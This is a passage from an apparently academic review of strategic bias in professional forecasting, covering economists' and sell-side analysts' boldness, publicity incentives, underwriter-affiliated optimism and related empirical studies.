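The findings for economists and analysts may conflict partly because the researchers measured boldness differently. Lamont measured a forecast's distance from the consensus. Clement and Tse classed a revised forecast as bold if it lay above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding if it lay between them. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share. An analyst who cuts her forecast from $2.60 to $2.30 is herding by Clement and Tse's definition,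 while a colleague who moves from $2.00 to $2.05 is bold, although his forecast is much closer to the consensus. The first analyst may still have published exactly what she believes, after learning that her old forecast was too high.

The economists' forecasts appear in the survey together, but analysts publish one after another. An analyst with fresh news will often differ from a consensus that includes old forecasts, and her bold forecast is accurate because her information is newer. Analysts may also learn things about a company that their rivals don't know, whereas economists mostly share the same official statistics. An economist who departs from the consensus is therefore more likely to be using an unusual model, making an error or trying to be noticed.

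Clement and Tse found another sign that bold analysts were using real information. If an analyst fully uses what she has learned, the size and direction of her revision shouldn't predict the error that remains. Revisions predicted the remaining errors more strongly for herding forecasts than for bold ones, so the herding analysts seem to have left out more of their information.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, estimated that analysts on average give their private information more weight than is efficient, so analysts as a group are not necessarily too timid. They overweight it more when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus. A bold forecast can be more accurate than one that stays close to the consensus, because it contains better information, and still exaggerate that information. The link with favourable forecasts also suggests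 that some of what looks like boldness is optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that optimism brings career rewards of its own.

### Winners, losers and the middle

Clarke and Subramanian (2006), in *Dynamic Forecasting Behavior by Analysts*, found that analysts who had done much better or much worse than their peers made bolder forecasts than those in the middle. If boldness simply reflected skill, the worst performers should be the least bold. Zwiebel's model of managers, in which people of middling ability conform most, predicts a similar pattern. Clement and Tse's finding that boldness rises with past accuracy can also be true, because boldness can rise on average even if the worst performers are bolder than those in the middle.

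The most and least successful analysts are probably bold for different reasons. A successful analyst may have better information, more confidence or a safer job. An unsuccessful one has less to lose. If she expects to lose her job or bonus anyway, a forecast near the consensus won't help her, but an unusual one might.

Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, looked for this kind of gamble within a single period. They treated analysts as competing in two tournaments, one for a place on the industry's "All-star" list and one for standing within their own firm. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind at an interim date were more likely than those ahead to become bolder for the rest of the period. The difference was greater when less of the period remained and when the analysts were inexperienced.

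Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this result. Falling behind ought to make people trust their own judgement less, and an honest analyst who learned that her information was poor should move toward the consensus. The timing also suggests strategy, because the end of a tournament affects an analyst's rewards but not the quality of her information.

The behaviour of inexperienced analysts here is compatible with Hong, Kubik and Solomon's finding that they stay close to the consensus, which concerns their level of boldness rather than changes in it. A beginner can be cautious on average and still make bolder forecasts when she is performing poorly, and the threat of dismissal could encourage both.

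### Where the analysts who leave go

The claim that employers punish boldness assumes that analysts who left their jobs were dismissed. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) checked this assumption in *Navigating Wall Street* by searching LinkedIn, regulatory records and other websites for the later careers of analysts who left the I/B/E/S database between 2007 and 2013. They identified the next job of 1,825 analysts who found one within a year and had not left because their brokerage closed.

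Of these, 587, or 32%, had gone to the buy side, meaning hedge funds, mutual funds and other institutions that invest money rather than sell research. Another 471 had joined research firms that I/B/E/S doesn't cover, 347 had taken corporate jobs and 420 had gone elsewhere, including government and universities. Many analysts regard a buy-side job as a promotion. In a recruitment firm's survey that Cen and colleagues cite, the most popular next step was private equity, followed by hedge funds.

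The 32% may be too high for leavers as a whole. The researchers traced only about 56% of the 3,239 people they searched for, and those who landed good jobs may be more likely to advertise them online. Even if none of the untraced analysts went to the buy side within a year, the share would still be 18%.

The analysts who moved to the buy side were no less accurate than those who stayed in sell-side research, and the more accurate among them tended to join hedge funds, private equity firms or venture capital funds. When Cen and colleagues removed these analysts from the group of leavers, the link between inaccurate forecasts and departure became stronger. Counting them as failures had therefore hidden some of the penalty for inaccuracy.

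Analysts who moved to the buy side were bolder than those who didn't change jobs, so some analysts who appear to have been pushed out for bold forecasts may have left for buy-side jobs. This weakens the evidence that analysts herd out of fear more than it weakens the evidence that inaccurate analysts lose their jobs.

Cen and colleagues' finding doesn't overturn Hong, Kubik and Solomon's result, which concerned inexperienced analysts in particular and came from an earlier period, when fewer analysts may have moved to the buy side. Buy-side recruitment could explain that result only if funds had favoured bold beginners over equally accurate bold veterans. Cen and colleagues also had no direct record of why analysts left. They treated departures as probably voluntary unless the brokerage had closed, so their leavers could include analysts whose employers had dismissed them or encouraged them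 to look for other jobs.

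## Publicity and contrarian economic forecasts

Lamont suggested that economists who start their own firms make bold forecasts to get publicity. Laster and colleagues turned a similar idea into a model in which employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, and tested it on twenty years of *Blue Chip* forecasts.

### A prize shared among those who are right

Laster and colleagues suppose that forecasters have two kinds of customers. Intensive users monitor each forecaster's record, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. A firm can therefore gain from one conspicuous success even if its record is mediocre. It also risks little bad publicity if it does badly, because newspapers depend on forecasters to fill in their surveys and so have good reason to celebrate the winner but little reason to name the person who came last.

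In the model, a forecaster earns:

pay = salary − s × (outcome − forecast)² + b × P / n

She receives the last term only if her forecast is exactly right. P is the value of the publicity, n is the number of forecasters who published the winning number and so split the publicity, and b is the fraction of her firm's share that the firm passes on to her. The weight s sets how much she loses for being inaccurate.

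These forecasters have no private evidence, unlike the contestants in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. They all agree on the probability of each outcome, and they know roughly what everyone else will publish. This is a simplification, but economists do discuss their forecasts in public, and the December forecasts in *Blue Chip* closely resemble the November ones.

Suppose forty forecasters all believe that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If employers care only about accuracy, all forty publish the mean, 2%.

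Now suppose employers care only about publicity. If all forty forecasters published 2%, each would have a 50% chance of winning a fortieth of the prize. Anyone who switched to 3% would have a 25% chance of winning all of it. Forecasters therefore keep switching until every number offers the same expected share, which happens when ten publish 1%, twenty publish 2% and ten publish 3%. A forecast of 2% is twice as likely to be right as either of the others, but twice as many people would share the prize. In general, the proportion of forecasters who publish each value equals the probability of that value.

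If employers care about both, the number of forecasters who publish x is:

n(x) = bP × f(x) / [k + s × (x − µ)²]

Here f(x) is the probability of x, µ is the mean, and k is a constant that makes the numbers of forecasters add up to forty. Suppose the winners share $60,000 and each forecaster loses $2,000 times the square of her error. Thirty forecasters then publish 2%, and five publish each of the other values. A forecaster at 2% has a 50% chance of a $2,000 share, so she expects to win $1,000. One at 3% expects to win $3,000 but to lose $2,000 more for inaccuracy, so she has no reason to change her forecast.

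| Published forecast | Probability | Accuracy only | Publicity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3% | 25% | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The economists in this example agree about everything, but a reader who saw ten forecasts of 1% and ten of 3% would conclude that they disagreed. Their beliefs can be inferred from the whole set of forecasts, though not from any single one, at least when publicity is all that matters. In that case, a quarter of the forecasters choose 1% because it has a one-in-four chance of happening.

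If employers differ in how much they reward publicity relative to accuracy, forecasters who earn relatively more from publicity make forecasts further from the middle of the range. Laster and colleagues could test this prediction because they knew where each forecaster worked.

### When the average is still wrong

In the example, the forecasts above 2% balance those below it, so the consensus equals everyone's honest forecast. Laster and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the probabilities are symmetric around the mean. They expect the consensus to be nearly unbiased when they are nearly symmetric, since crowding on one side gives forecasters a reason to switch to the other.

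A small chance of a deep recession can upset this balance. Suppose growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 40% chance of being 3%, and a 10% chance of being −2%. The mean is still 2%. If forecasters cared only about publicity, twenty out of forty would publish 2%, sixteen would publish 3% and four would publish −2%, so the consensus would also be 2%.

With the mixed pay scheme, however, 32 forecasters publish 2% and eight publish 3%. Nobody predicts the recession, because a one-in-ten chance of $60,000 is worth only $6,000, even to a sole winner, while a forecast four points from the mean adds $32,000 to the expected penalty for inaccuracy. The consensus is 2.2%, although every forecaster believes the mean is 2%. Averaging more forecasts from the same kind of people wouldn't correct this difference.

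### Who strays from the *Blue Chip* consensus

Laster and colleagues studied 129 firms, using the 1,197 forecasts of next year's growth that the firms gave in the December issues of *Blue Chip*. The newsletter's editor helped them sort the firms by type. The researchers expected industrial corporations to stay closest to the consensus and independent forecasters to stray furthest.

| Type of firm | Average distance from consensus, in percentage points |
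|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Other | 0.45 |
| Econometric modelers | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

The two extremes were as expected, and the gap between them is large for a variable that usually lies between 2% and 4%. But firm type explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus. Most of the variation came from differences between firms of the same type or between years.

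The type of firm explained less than 1% of the variation in signed deviations, which count forecasts above the consensus as positive and those below it as negative. Independent forecasters were bold in both directions, as the model predicts. Ito found that firms' exchange-rate forecasts suited their own industries. These results are only weak evidence against such a bias here, because most of these firms would benefit from strong growth.

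The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but no firm did so in both periods. Some of the consensus's advantage would exist even if everyone were honest, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. Forecasters could see how well the consensus performed, yet they didn't copy it. Laster and colleagues argue that copying it would never win them publicity, whereas Ehrbeck and Waldmann suggest that forecasters are overconfident.

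### Different incentives or different economics

Independent forecasters may also have been bold because they sincerely held unusual views. A consultant may have her own theory of the business cycle, and a client who already receives a bank's forecast has little reason to pay for a similar one. If their views were sincere, the market for publicity would affect which economists start their own firms and stay in business, but each could still publish what she believed.

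Poorer information alone is a less convincing explanation, because an honest forecaster who knew her information was poor would stay close to the consensus. Poor information would make her forecasts bold only if she didn't realise how poor it was.

Mitchell and Pearce found similar differences between employers in the *Journal* panel. They argue that incentives must be the cause, because economists in every industry can obtain the same macroeconomic data. This is a good argument that the differences don't come from unequal information, but economists with the same data can still reach different conclusions because they use different models.

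Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect and accept that forecasters sincerely disagree to some extent. They point out that disagreement reduces the need for strategy. If one economist honestly expects 1.8% and another expects 2.2%, their forecasts already differ, so they don't have to shade them as much to stand out. The 0.82 points therefore combine sincere disagreement and strategy in unknown proportions, and the gap of 0.45 points between independents and corporations doesn't measure strategic bias.

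### The Rolodex hypothesis

In the model, an unusual forecast attracts attention only if it proves right. Laster and colleagues also describe an alternative, which they call the *Rolodex hypothesis* after the rotating card file in which journalists kept their contacts. Someone preparing a story or a business plan may want to hear the most optimistic and the most pessimistic cases. That person will call an economist known as a permanent bull or bear, whether or not her forecasts come true.

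The two kinds of publicity give forecasters different reasons to make unusual forecasts. A forecaster who wants to win the prize needs a plausible number that few others have chosen. If several rivals join her at 3%, she should move, perhaps to 1%. A forecaster who wants to be in reporters' Rolodexes needs to be recognisable, so she should stay on the same side of the consensus year after year. She also has no particular reason to keep her forecasts plausible.

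Persistent optimism or pessimism would therefore favour the Rolodex hypothesis, while frequent switching between them would count against it. Persistence wouldn't refute the prize model, however, because that model covers a single period and doesn't predict which side a forecaster will choose next. The tiny effect of employer type on signed deviations doesn't rule out persistence, because the deviations would cancel out if half of the independents were always optimistic and the other half always pessimistic.

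Batchelor and Dua have studied this kind of positioning as product differentiation, in which a forecaster tries to offer something her competitors don't. According to Mitchell and Pearce, Batchelor and Dua also tested individual forecasters in *Blue Chip* and found that most were unbiased. This makes it unlikely that the panel consisted mainly of extreme permanent bulls and bears, although tests on short records can easily miss a modest bias.

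Mitchell and Pearce found persistent leanings in the *Journal* panel, firmly rejecting the hypothesis that all the economists had the same average signed deviation from the consensus. As a group, independent forecasters predicted lower interest rates and more yen to the dollar than the rest of the panel.

This is the pattern the Rolodex hypothesis predicts, but an economist who sincerely believes that inflation is under control would also predict low interest rates every year, and she might be right. Wherever Mitchell and Pearce found a statistically clear bias in an individual's Treasury bill forecasts, the forecasts were too high, so forecasting low was often sensible in that period. A researcher would need to know whether a pessimist's views become less extreme when nobody is paying attention to tell whether she is sincere or is being pessimistic for the publicity.

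### Research institutes in Japan

Laster and colleagues' model implies that forecasters who seek publicity should be bolder and less accurate. Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, criticised Laster and colleagues for formally testing only the implication about boldness, although they had noted that independent forecasters also made the largest errors. He tested both implications on the growth forecasts that 53 Japanese institutions published each December between 1980 and 2005 for the current and next fiscal years.

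Ashiya expected research institutes to gain most from publicity and trading companies to gain least, since trading companies use forecasts only for their own planning. He also expected publicity to affect forecasts for the next year more than those for the current year, because half of the current year's data were already known and the press gave more attention to the year ahead.

The research institutes made the boldest forecasts for both years. The trading companies stayed closest to the consensus, but only in their forecasts for the next year, as Ashiya had expected.

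The results for accuracy were less clear. Trading companies had significantly smaller errors in their forecasts for the next year. Research institutes had the largest errors of any group for both years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ashiya regards this as considerable support for the publicity explanation. That seems too generous, because he didn't establish that the forecasters with the most reason to seek attention were less accurate, only that those with the least reason were more accurate.

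Ashiya also tested a rival explanation from his earlier work with Doi, that forecasters depart from the consensus when they are confident in their own ability. If this were true, bolder forecasts should have been more accurate. They were less accurate, and bolder forecasters did not do better within any of the five types of institution. These results don't prove that forecasters exaggerated. The consensus pools evidence that each forecaster lacks, so even an honest forecaster who ends up far from it has probably been misled by her own evidence.

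The research institutes were also more optimistic on average than the other institutions. A symmetric contest for a prize wouldn't push their forecasts in one direction. Their optimism fits the Rolodex hypothesis better, but it also fits a sincere difference in outlook.

### Bold forecasts that contain information

Bold forecasts can be useful. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, examined Bloomberg's surveys of economists from 1997 to 2016, covering 43 American data releases such as monthly employment and retail sales. They asked whether a few unusual forecasts could help predict how far the official figure would differ from the median forecast.

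Their measure was the mean forecast minus the median. If nine economists expect 200,000 new jobs and one expects 300,000, the median is 200,000 and the mean is 210,000, so the measure is +10,000. When the measure was positive, the official figure tended to exceed the median. The relationship had this direction for 93% of the indicators and was statistically significant for 72%.

A simpler model, based only on economists' tendency to stay too close to the previous release, explained 4% of the variation in surprises on average. When Félix and colleagues added their measure and six other variables, the share rose to 17%, so the bold forecasts account for only part of the improvement.

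Félix and colleagues conclude that bold forecasters have superior private information and behave strategically. Better information alone could explain the result, though. If an economist has learned something about hiring and honestly publishes a forecast of 300,000, she will move the mean forecast in the right direction without exaggerating.

The result doesn't require private information. Suppose all ten economists have the same information and believe there is a 90% chance of 200,000 new jobs and a 10% chance of 300,000. If they care only about publicity, nine publish the lower figure and one publishes the higher one. The official figure will then exceed the median forecast by 10,000 on average, exactly as the measure predicts.

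If publicity were the cause, the effect should be stronger for the releases that attract the most attention. Félix and colleagues measured a release's popularity by the number of economists who forecast it. Their measure had a positive and statistically significant effect for 70% of all indicators and for seven of the nine most popular. That difference is too small to tell us much.

### Publishing early to be noticed

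An analyst can also attract attention by publishing before anyone else. Almost all sell-side analysts privately estimate a company's distant earnings to value its shares, but only about 15% publish earnings forecasts three years ahead. *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (2024) examines why they do.

The study found that errors in these early forecasts hurt an analyst's chances of promotion. The early forecasts were 40% to 50% less accurate than the same analysts' other forecasts. Distant earnings are widely known to be hard to predict, but employers didn't fully allow for this when deciding promotions.

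Analysts were more likely to publish early if their brokerage had more to gain from publicity, for instance because it relied heavily on trading fees. The difference was three or four percentage points, about half the average rate. Analysts at brokerages, which publish research to attract clients, were also far more likely to publish early than analysts at investment funds, which don't.

The rewards for publishing early depended on the employer. At brokerages that valued publicity, analysts who did so were less likely to lose their jobs, including after mergers, which often left brokerages with more analysts than they needed. But the same analysts were less likely to move to the most prestigious brokerages. If early forecasts were mainly a way to show ability, they should have helped with such moves.

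These analysts may have been entirely honest. Publicity appears to have influenced whether they published an estimate, but the study doesn't show that they changed their estimates. People who publish forecasts may hold different views from those who don't, so a survey of published forecasts can misrepresent what the profession believes even if every forecast in it is honest.

### Forecasters who called extreme events

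Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and checked it against two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. If attention goes to people who predicted something surprising, it may therefore go to poor forecasters.

In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reported that the economists closest to conventional wisdom made the most accurate forecasts of inflation and interest rates overall. Those who became famous for one or two contrarian successes were wrong more often than not. The forecaster with the best record on extreme events was the least accurate overall.

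The growth example from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. A careful forecaster averages her evidence with the public estimate of 2%. A colleague with equally good evidence overreacts to it, ignoring the public estimate and publishing whatever his evidence suggests.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in percentage points | 0.71 | 1.00 |
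| How often the forecast exceeds 4% | 0.2% of years | 7.9% of years |
| Share of years with growth above 4% that the forecaster predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of forecasts above 4% that proved right | 61% | 18% |

Growth exceeds 4% in about one year in 44. When it does, the overreacting forecaster is ten times as likely to have predicted it. Someone who looks only at those years will think the overreacting forecaster is much better, and would rate a forecaster who predicted a boom every year even higher. But the overreacting forecaster's typical error is about 40% larger, and more than four in five of his boom predictions are wrong.

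Denrell and Fang's explanation is that these forecasters make sincere mistakes. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that irrational forecasters, who overreact to what they see, are more likely to make extreme calls. A forecaster who exaggerated for publicity would produce the same kind of record, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that employers and journalists who reward spectacular successes without checking the rest of the record will favour both kinds of forecaster.

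The field evidence is weaker than the theoretical argument. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the *Journal* data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was unusual. Three years contain few extreme outcomes, and the economists all faced the same surprises, so one unexpected swing in interest rates could affect the whole ranking. The model doesn't depend on those three years, but showing how often real forecasters fit it would take longer records.

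## Optimism that serves employers, clients and sources

Publicity can reward a forecaster for standing out on either side of the consensus. Sell-side analysts also deal with people who usually gain only when an analyst is optimistic: their employer's bankers and salespeople, clients who already own the shares, and the managers of the companies they cover. In theory, the motive to please these people should push analysts' forecasts toward optimism.

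### How a favourable report earns money

When a company sells new shares, an investment bank usually acts as its *underwriter*, selling the shares to investors for a fee. Companies choose underwriters partly for their analysts. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys of executives whose companies first sold shares to the public in the 1990s. About 75% said the quality of a bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in their choice. Analysts who helped win this business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo that described a policy of making no negative or controversial comments about the bank's clients.

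A bank that keeps a client happy can expect more fees. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found that the lead underwriter of one share offering took part in 78% of the same company's later offerings.

Favourable reports also bring in trading commissions, because any client can act on a recommendation to buy, while a recommendation to sell mainly interests clients who already own the shares. Those clients may press the analyst to keep her rating high.

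Managers can reward an analyst with information. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) describes managers who phone analysts to complain about low ratings, and who used to freeze out analysts who didn't give favourable ones.

Analysts have reasons to be accurate too. Their pay depends partly on an annual poll in which *Institutional Investor* magazine asks more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank them. Only two of the poll's four criteria, stock picking and earnings estimates, directly concern accuracy. The other two are written reports and overall service.

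### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

Lin and McNichols studied 2,400 offerings of new shares between 1989 and 1994 by American companies that were already listed. They matched the last report that the lead underwriter's analyst published before each offering with an unaffiliated analyst's report on the same company. For recommendations and earnings forecasts, the two reports had to appear within 60 days of each other. This gave 436 pairs of recommendations.

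| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Buy | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| Hold | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Sell or strong sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Forecast of this year's earnings, relative to share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Forecast of next year's earnings, relative to share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast of long-term earnings growth | 21.3% | 20.7% |

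The underwriters' analysts gave much more favourable recommendations than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were almost the same. Their long-term growth forecasts were slightly higher.

Lin and McNichols point out that the two groups differed most on the judgements hardest to check. A company announces its earnings every year, but a growth forecast can't be checked for five years. Recommendations often come without a time horizon or an expected return, so it can be unclear whether one has failed. An analyst who wants to please a client therefore takes less risk by raising a recommendation than by raising an earnings forecast.

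However, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in returns between shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts and shares recommended by other analysts. They measured the return on each share for up to 250 trading days, stopping earlier if the analyst changed the recommendation or dropped the company.

Michaely and Womack examined 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and the 214 buy recommendations that analysts made within a year of those offerings. Over the next 12 months, shares recommended by the lead underwriter's analyst returned 5.3 percentage points less than shares in companies of similar size, while shares recommended by other analysts returned 13.1 points more. The gap between the two groups was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack controlled for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation.

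To test whether the banks that underwrote the weakest companies also had the weakest analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other newly listed companies. At 12 of the 14 banks, the recommended companies that weren't clients did better.

The studies may have reached different results on returns because they measured different things. Lin and McNichols compared different analysts' ratings of companies that had all sold new shares, so they would miss much of the harm done by recommending the wrong companies. Michaely and Womack captured that harm, but they followed each share for 12 months even if the analyst withdrew her recommendation after three. Newly listed companies also have shorter public records, which gives analysts more room to be wrong or misleading.

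### Promotion for optimists

Hong and Kubik's study of analysts' careers suggests that optimism benefits the analyst as well as the bank. They followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved to more or less prestigious employers.

Accurate analysts had better careers. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose earnings forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to advance. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, both for analysts who covered companies that their own bank had underwritten and during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

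This is fairly direct evidence that employers rewarded optimism, because Hong and Kubik controlled for the most obvious alternative explanation, that the optimists were better forecasters. It doesn't show that analysts shaded their forecasts to earn the reward. If banks promote sincere optimists, the most prestigious brokerages will fill up with them even if every analyst publishes exactly what they believe.

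### Choosing the bank that likes you most

Companies can create a similar effect when they choose an underwriter. Suppose analysts at three banks value a company's shares at $18, $20 and $22. The company hires the third bank, which is likely to offer the best terms. That bank's analyst now counts as affiliated, and her valuation is $3 above the average of the other two, even though all three analysts published their honest estimates.

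This *selection objection* can also explain poor returns. If the shares are worth $20, the analyst who values them at $22 will recommend them at $21, and her clients will lose money. A careful analyst would realise that her bank probably won the business because she was too optimistic, and lower her estimate. If she doesn't, she has made an honest mistake.

Michaely and Womack acknowledge selection as an alternative explanation, and their comparison within banks doesn't rule it out. If each bank tends to win the companies it happens to overrate, its own clients will do worse than the other companies it recommends. They also acknowledge that analysts may become attached to companies their bank has brought to market and ignore bad news about them.

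Their evidence on timing is somewhat harder to explain without strategy. In the 30 trading days before an underwriter's analyst issued a buy recommendation, the shares fell by 1.6% on average relative to similar companies. Before other analysts' buy recommendations, the shares rose by 4.1%. Michaely and Womack suggest the underwriters were trying to support a falling share price. But an analyst who sincerely thinks shares are worth $22 would also be more likely to recommend buying them at $18 than at $21.

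Lin and McNichols used investors' reactions to try to separate the two explanations. In the first year after an offering, an unaffiliated analyst's "hold" lowered the share price by about 0.7% over three days, relative to companies of similar size. A "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst lowered it by about 2.8%. Investors' reactions to "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations differed little between the two groups of analysts.

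Lin and McNichols conclude that the underwriters' analysts were avoiding the word "sell" and that investors read their "hold" accordingly. If companies had merely chosen banks with sincerely optimistic analysts, investors should have discounted those analysts' "buy" recommendations as well. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Underwriters' analysts may know more about the company, which could have offset the discount on their "buy" recommendations. The test also measures what investors believed about the analysts' motives, and investors could have been wrong.

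The history of the recommendations fits both explanations, as Lin and McNichols acknowledge. On a five-point scale, the future lead underwriter's analysts were already 0.2 points more favourable than unaffiliated analysts three years before an offering. The gap reached 0.5 points in the six months after it, then returned to 0.2. Analysts may have inflated their ratings most when there was most business to win, or companies may have chosen to sell shares when a bank's analyst already had a high opinion of the company.

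O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) later found, according to Malmendier and Shanthikumar, that affiliated analysts were slower than unaffiliated ones to downgrade a company from "buy" or "hold", and faster to upgrade it from "hold". Selection explains why an analyst begins with a high opinion of a company, but it less easily explains why she is slow to lower it. She could still be sincerely reluctant to believe bad news.

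The selection explanation also assumes that companies prefer banks whose analysts like them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006), who found that analysts responded to the prospect of underwriting business but that their favourable recommendations didn't win that business. This is evidence against companies choosing banks for their published ratings, though companies might still choose banks for the valuations bankers offer in private. It also means that analysts may have inflated their recommendations for little gain.

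### Different messages for different investors

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a better test by comparing an analyst's recommendation with her earnings forecast for the same company. Both should be optimistic if she is sincerely too optimistic, whereas a strategic analyst can adjust each one to suit the people who use it.

The researchers first checked which investors respond to recommendations and which respond to earnings forecasts. In data on New York Stock Exchange trades, they treated trades under $20,000 as those of small investors and trades over $50,000 as those of large ones, mostly institutions. Small investors took recommendations literally, while large investors discounted them. When an earnings forecast changed, large investors bought if it had risen and sold if it had fallen, while small investors tended to buy in either case.

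An inflated recommendation can attract small investors without misleading many institutions. An inflated earnings forecast does little to attract small investors, who don't react to its direction, and it can annoy managers. Just before a company announces its results, managers want low forecasts that they can beat.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied stock analysts' forecasts and recommendations from 1994 to 2002. They counted an analyst as affiliated if her bank had helped underwrite the company's initial public offering in the past five years or a later offering in the past two. Among companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts' recommendations averaged 4.02 on a scale where 5 is "strong buy", compared with 3.87 for unaffiliated analysts. But the affiliated analysts' annual earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower than those of unaffiliated analysts.

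These averages could come from different analysts covering different companies, so the main test compared each analyst's earnings forecast with her own current recommendation of the same company, in the 80 days before the company announced its annual earnings. Affiliated analysts whose recommendations were furthest above the consensus recommendation tended to have earnings forecasts furthest below the consensus forecast, but there was no clear relationship among unaffiliated analysts.

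Sincere optimism doesn't easily produce this pattern. Suppose a company chose its bank because the analyst there overrates the company's prospects. She should rate the shares highly and expect earnings at least as high as other analysts do. If she disagrees with them only about the distant future, her forecast for this year should match theirs. To sincerely publish a low forecast and a high recommendation, she would have to expect an unusually bad year followed by an unusually good future. For sincere beliefs to explain the pattern, affiliated analysts would have to hold this combination more often than others.

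Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found the pattern when they looked only at analysts who covered both companies their bank had underwritten and companies it hadn't. These analysts' forecasts and recommendations diverged for the bank's clients but not, on average, for other companies, so a generally cautious or optimistic temperament can't explain the result.

Affiliated analysts' forecasts were no more accurate than other analysts'. They should have been more accurate if the affiliated analysts had published low forecasts because managers had privately warned them of a bad year.

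Affiliated analysts also waited 81 days longer than unaffiliated analysts to change a "strong buy" and 51 days longer to change a "buy", but the two groups revised their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed. If affiliated analysts had sincerely disbelieved bad news, they should have been slow to revise their forecasts too.

This is the best evidence in these studies that affiliated analysts shaded what they published, but the statistical support is only moderate. The negative relationship between forecasts and recommendations is significant at the 3% level in a one-sided test. Affiliated analysts' final forecasts were also more likely to fall below actual earnings, as we would expect if analysts were helping managers beat the forecasts, but this result is significant only at the 10% level and only in data from before the analyst scandals of 2001.

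*Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* compares how analysts treated companies their bank had underwritten with how they treated other companies. It finds that they were more optimistic about the bank's clients in both earnings forecasts and recommendations, so it doesn't show the same split. This would fit sincere optimism, or analysts who shaded both upward.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also estimated how common strategic behaviour was by subtracting each analyst's optimism about earnings from the optimism of her recommendation and counting any positive result as strategic. This classed 82% of observations from affiliated analysts and 76% from unaffiliated analysts as strategic. Both figures are probably much too high, because even a small, honest difference counts as strategic. A second measure, based on the recommendation implied by each analyst's own forecasts,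 put both groups at just over 50%.

None of these comparisons measures total strategic optimism. Unaffiliated analysts also want access to managers, and their employers also want commissions. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, add that a bank with no current business from a company may hope to win some later. The gap between the two groups therefore leaves out any strategic optimism they share. It also includes any difference due to selection, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the gap.

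### Optimism in exchange for information

Lim (2001) argues in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* that an analyst may become more accurate by publishing a forecast she knows is slightly too high. Managers give more information to analysts who publish favorable forecasts, and that information can reduce the analyst's error by more than the deliberate optimism adds.

The reasoning starts from a standard identity:

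average squared error = bias² + variance of the error

Suppose that an analyst who publishes her honest forecast has no bias and a typical error of 10 cents a share, so the variance is 100. Suppose also that each cent of optimism persuades managers to tell her enough to reduce the variance by 4. If she adds b cents to every forecast, her average squared error is:

b² + 100 − 4b

Her average squared error is smallest, at 96, when b is 2. Her typical error then falls from 10 cents to about 9.8. If she added 5 cents instead, her typical error would rise to about 10.2.

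The 2 cents are still a strategic bias, but a client who cares only about accuracy would prefer her forecast to that of an honest analyst whom managers ignore. A client who knew about the 2 cents could subtract them and reduce the typical error to about 9.6 cents.

Lim's model predicts more optimism when managers' help is worth more to the analyst, as it is when a company's earnings are hard to predict from public information. Individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with this. However, analysts can also most easily be sincerely wrong about companies whose earnings are hard to predict, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were trading optimism for access.

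Analysts who want access to managers may sometimes have reason to forecast low. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), who found that analysts' annual earnings forecasts tend to be too high early in the year and too low just before the company announces its results. Managers may welcome both, because high early forecasts make the company look good and low final ones are easy to beat. An analyst who did what managers wanted all year could therefore have an average error close to zero.

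### Exporters, importers and the yen

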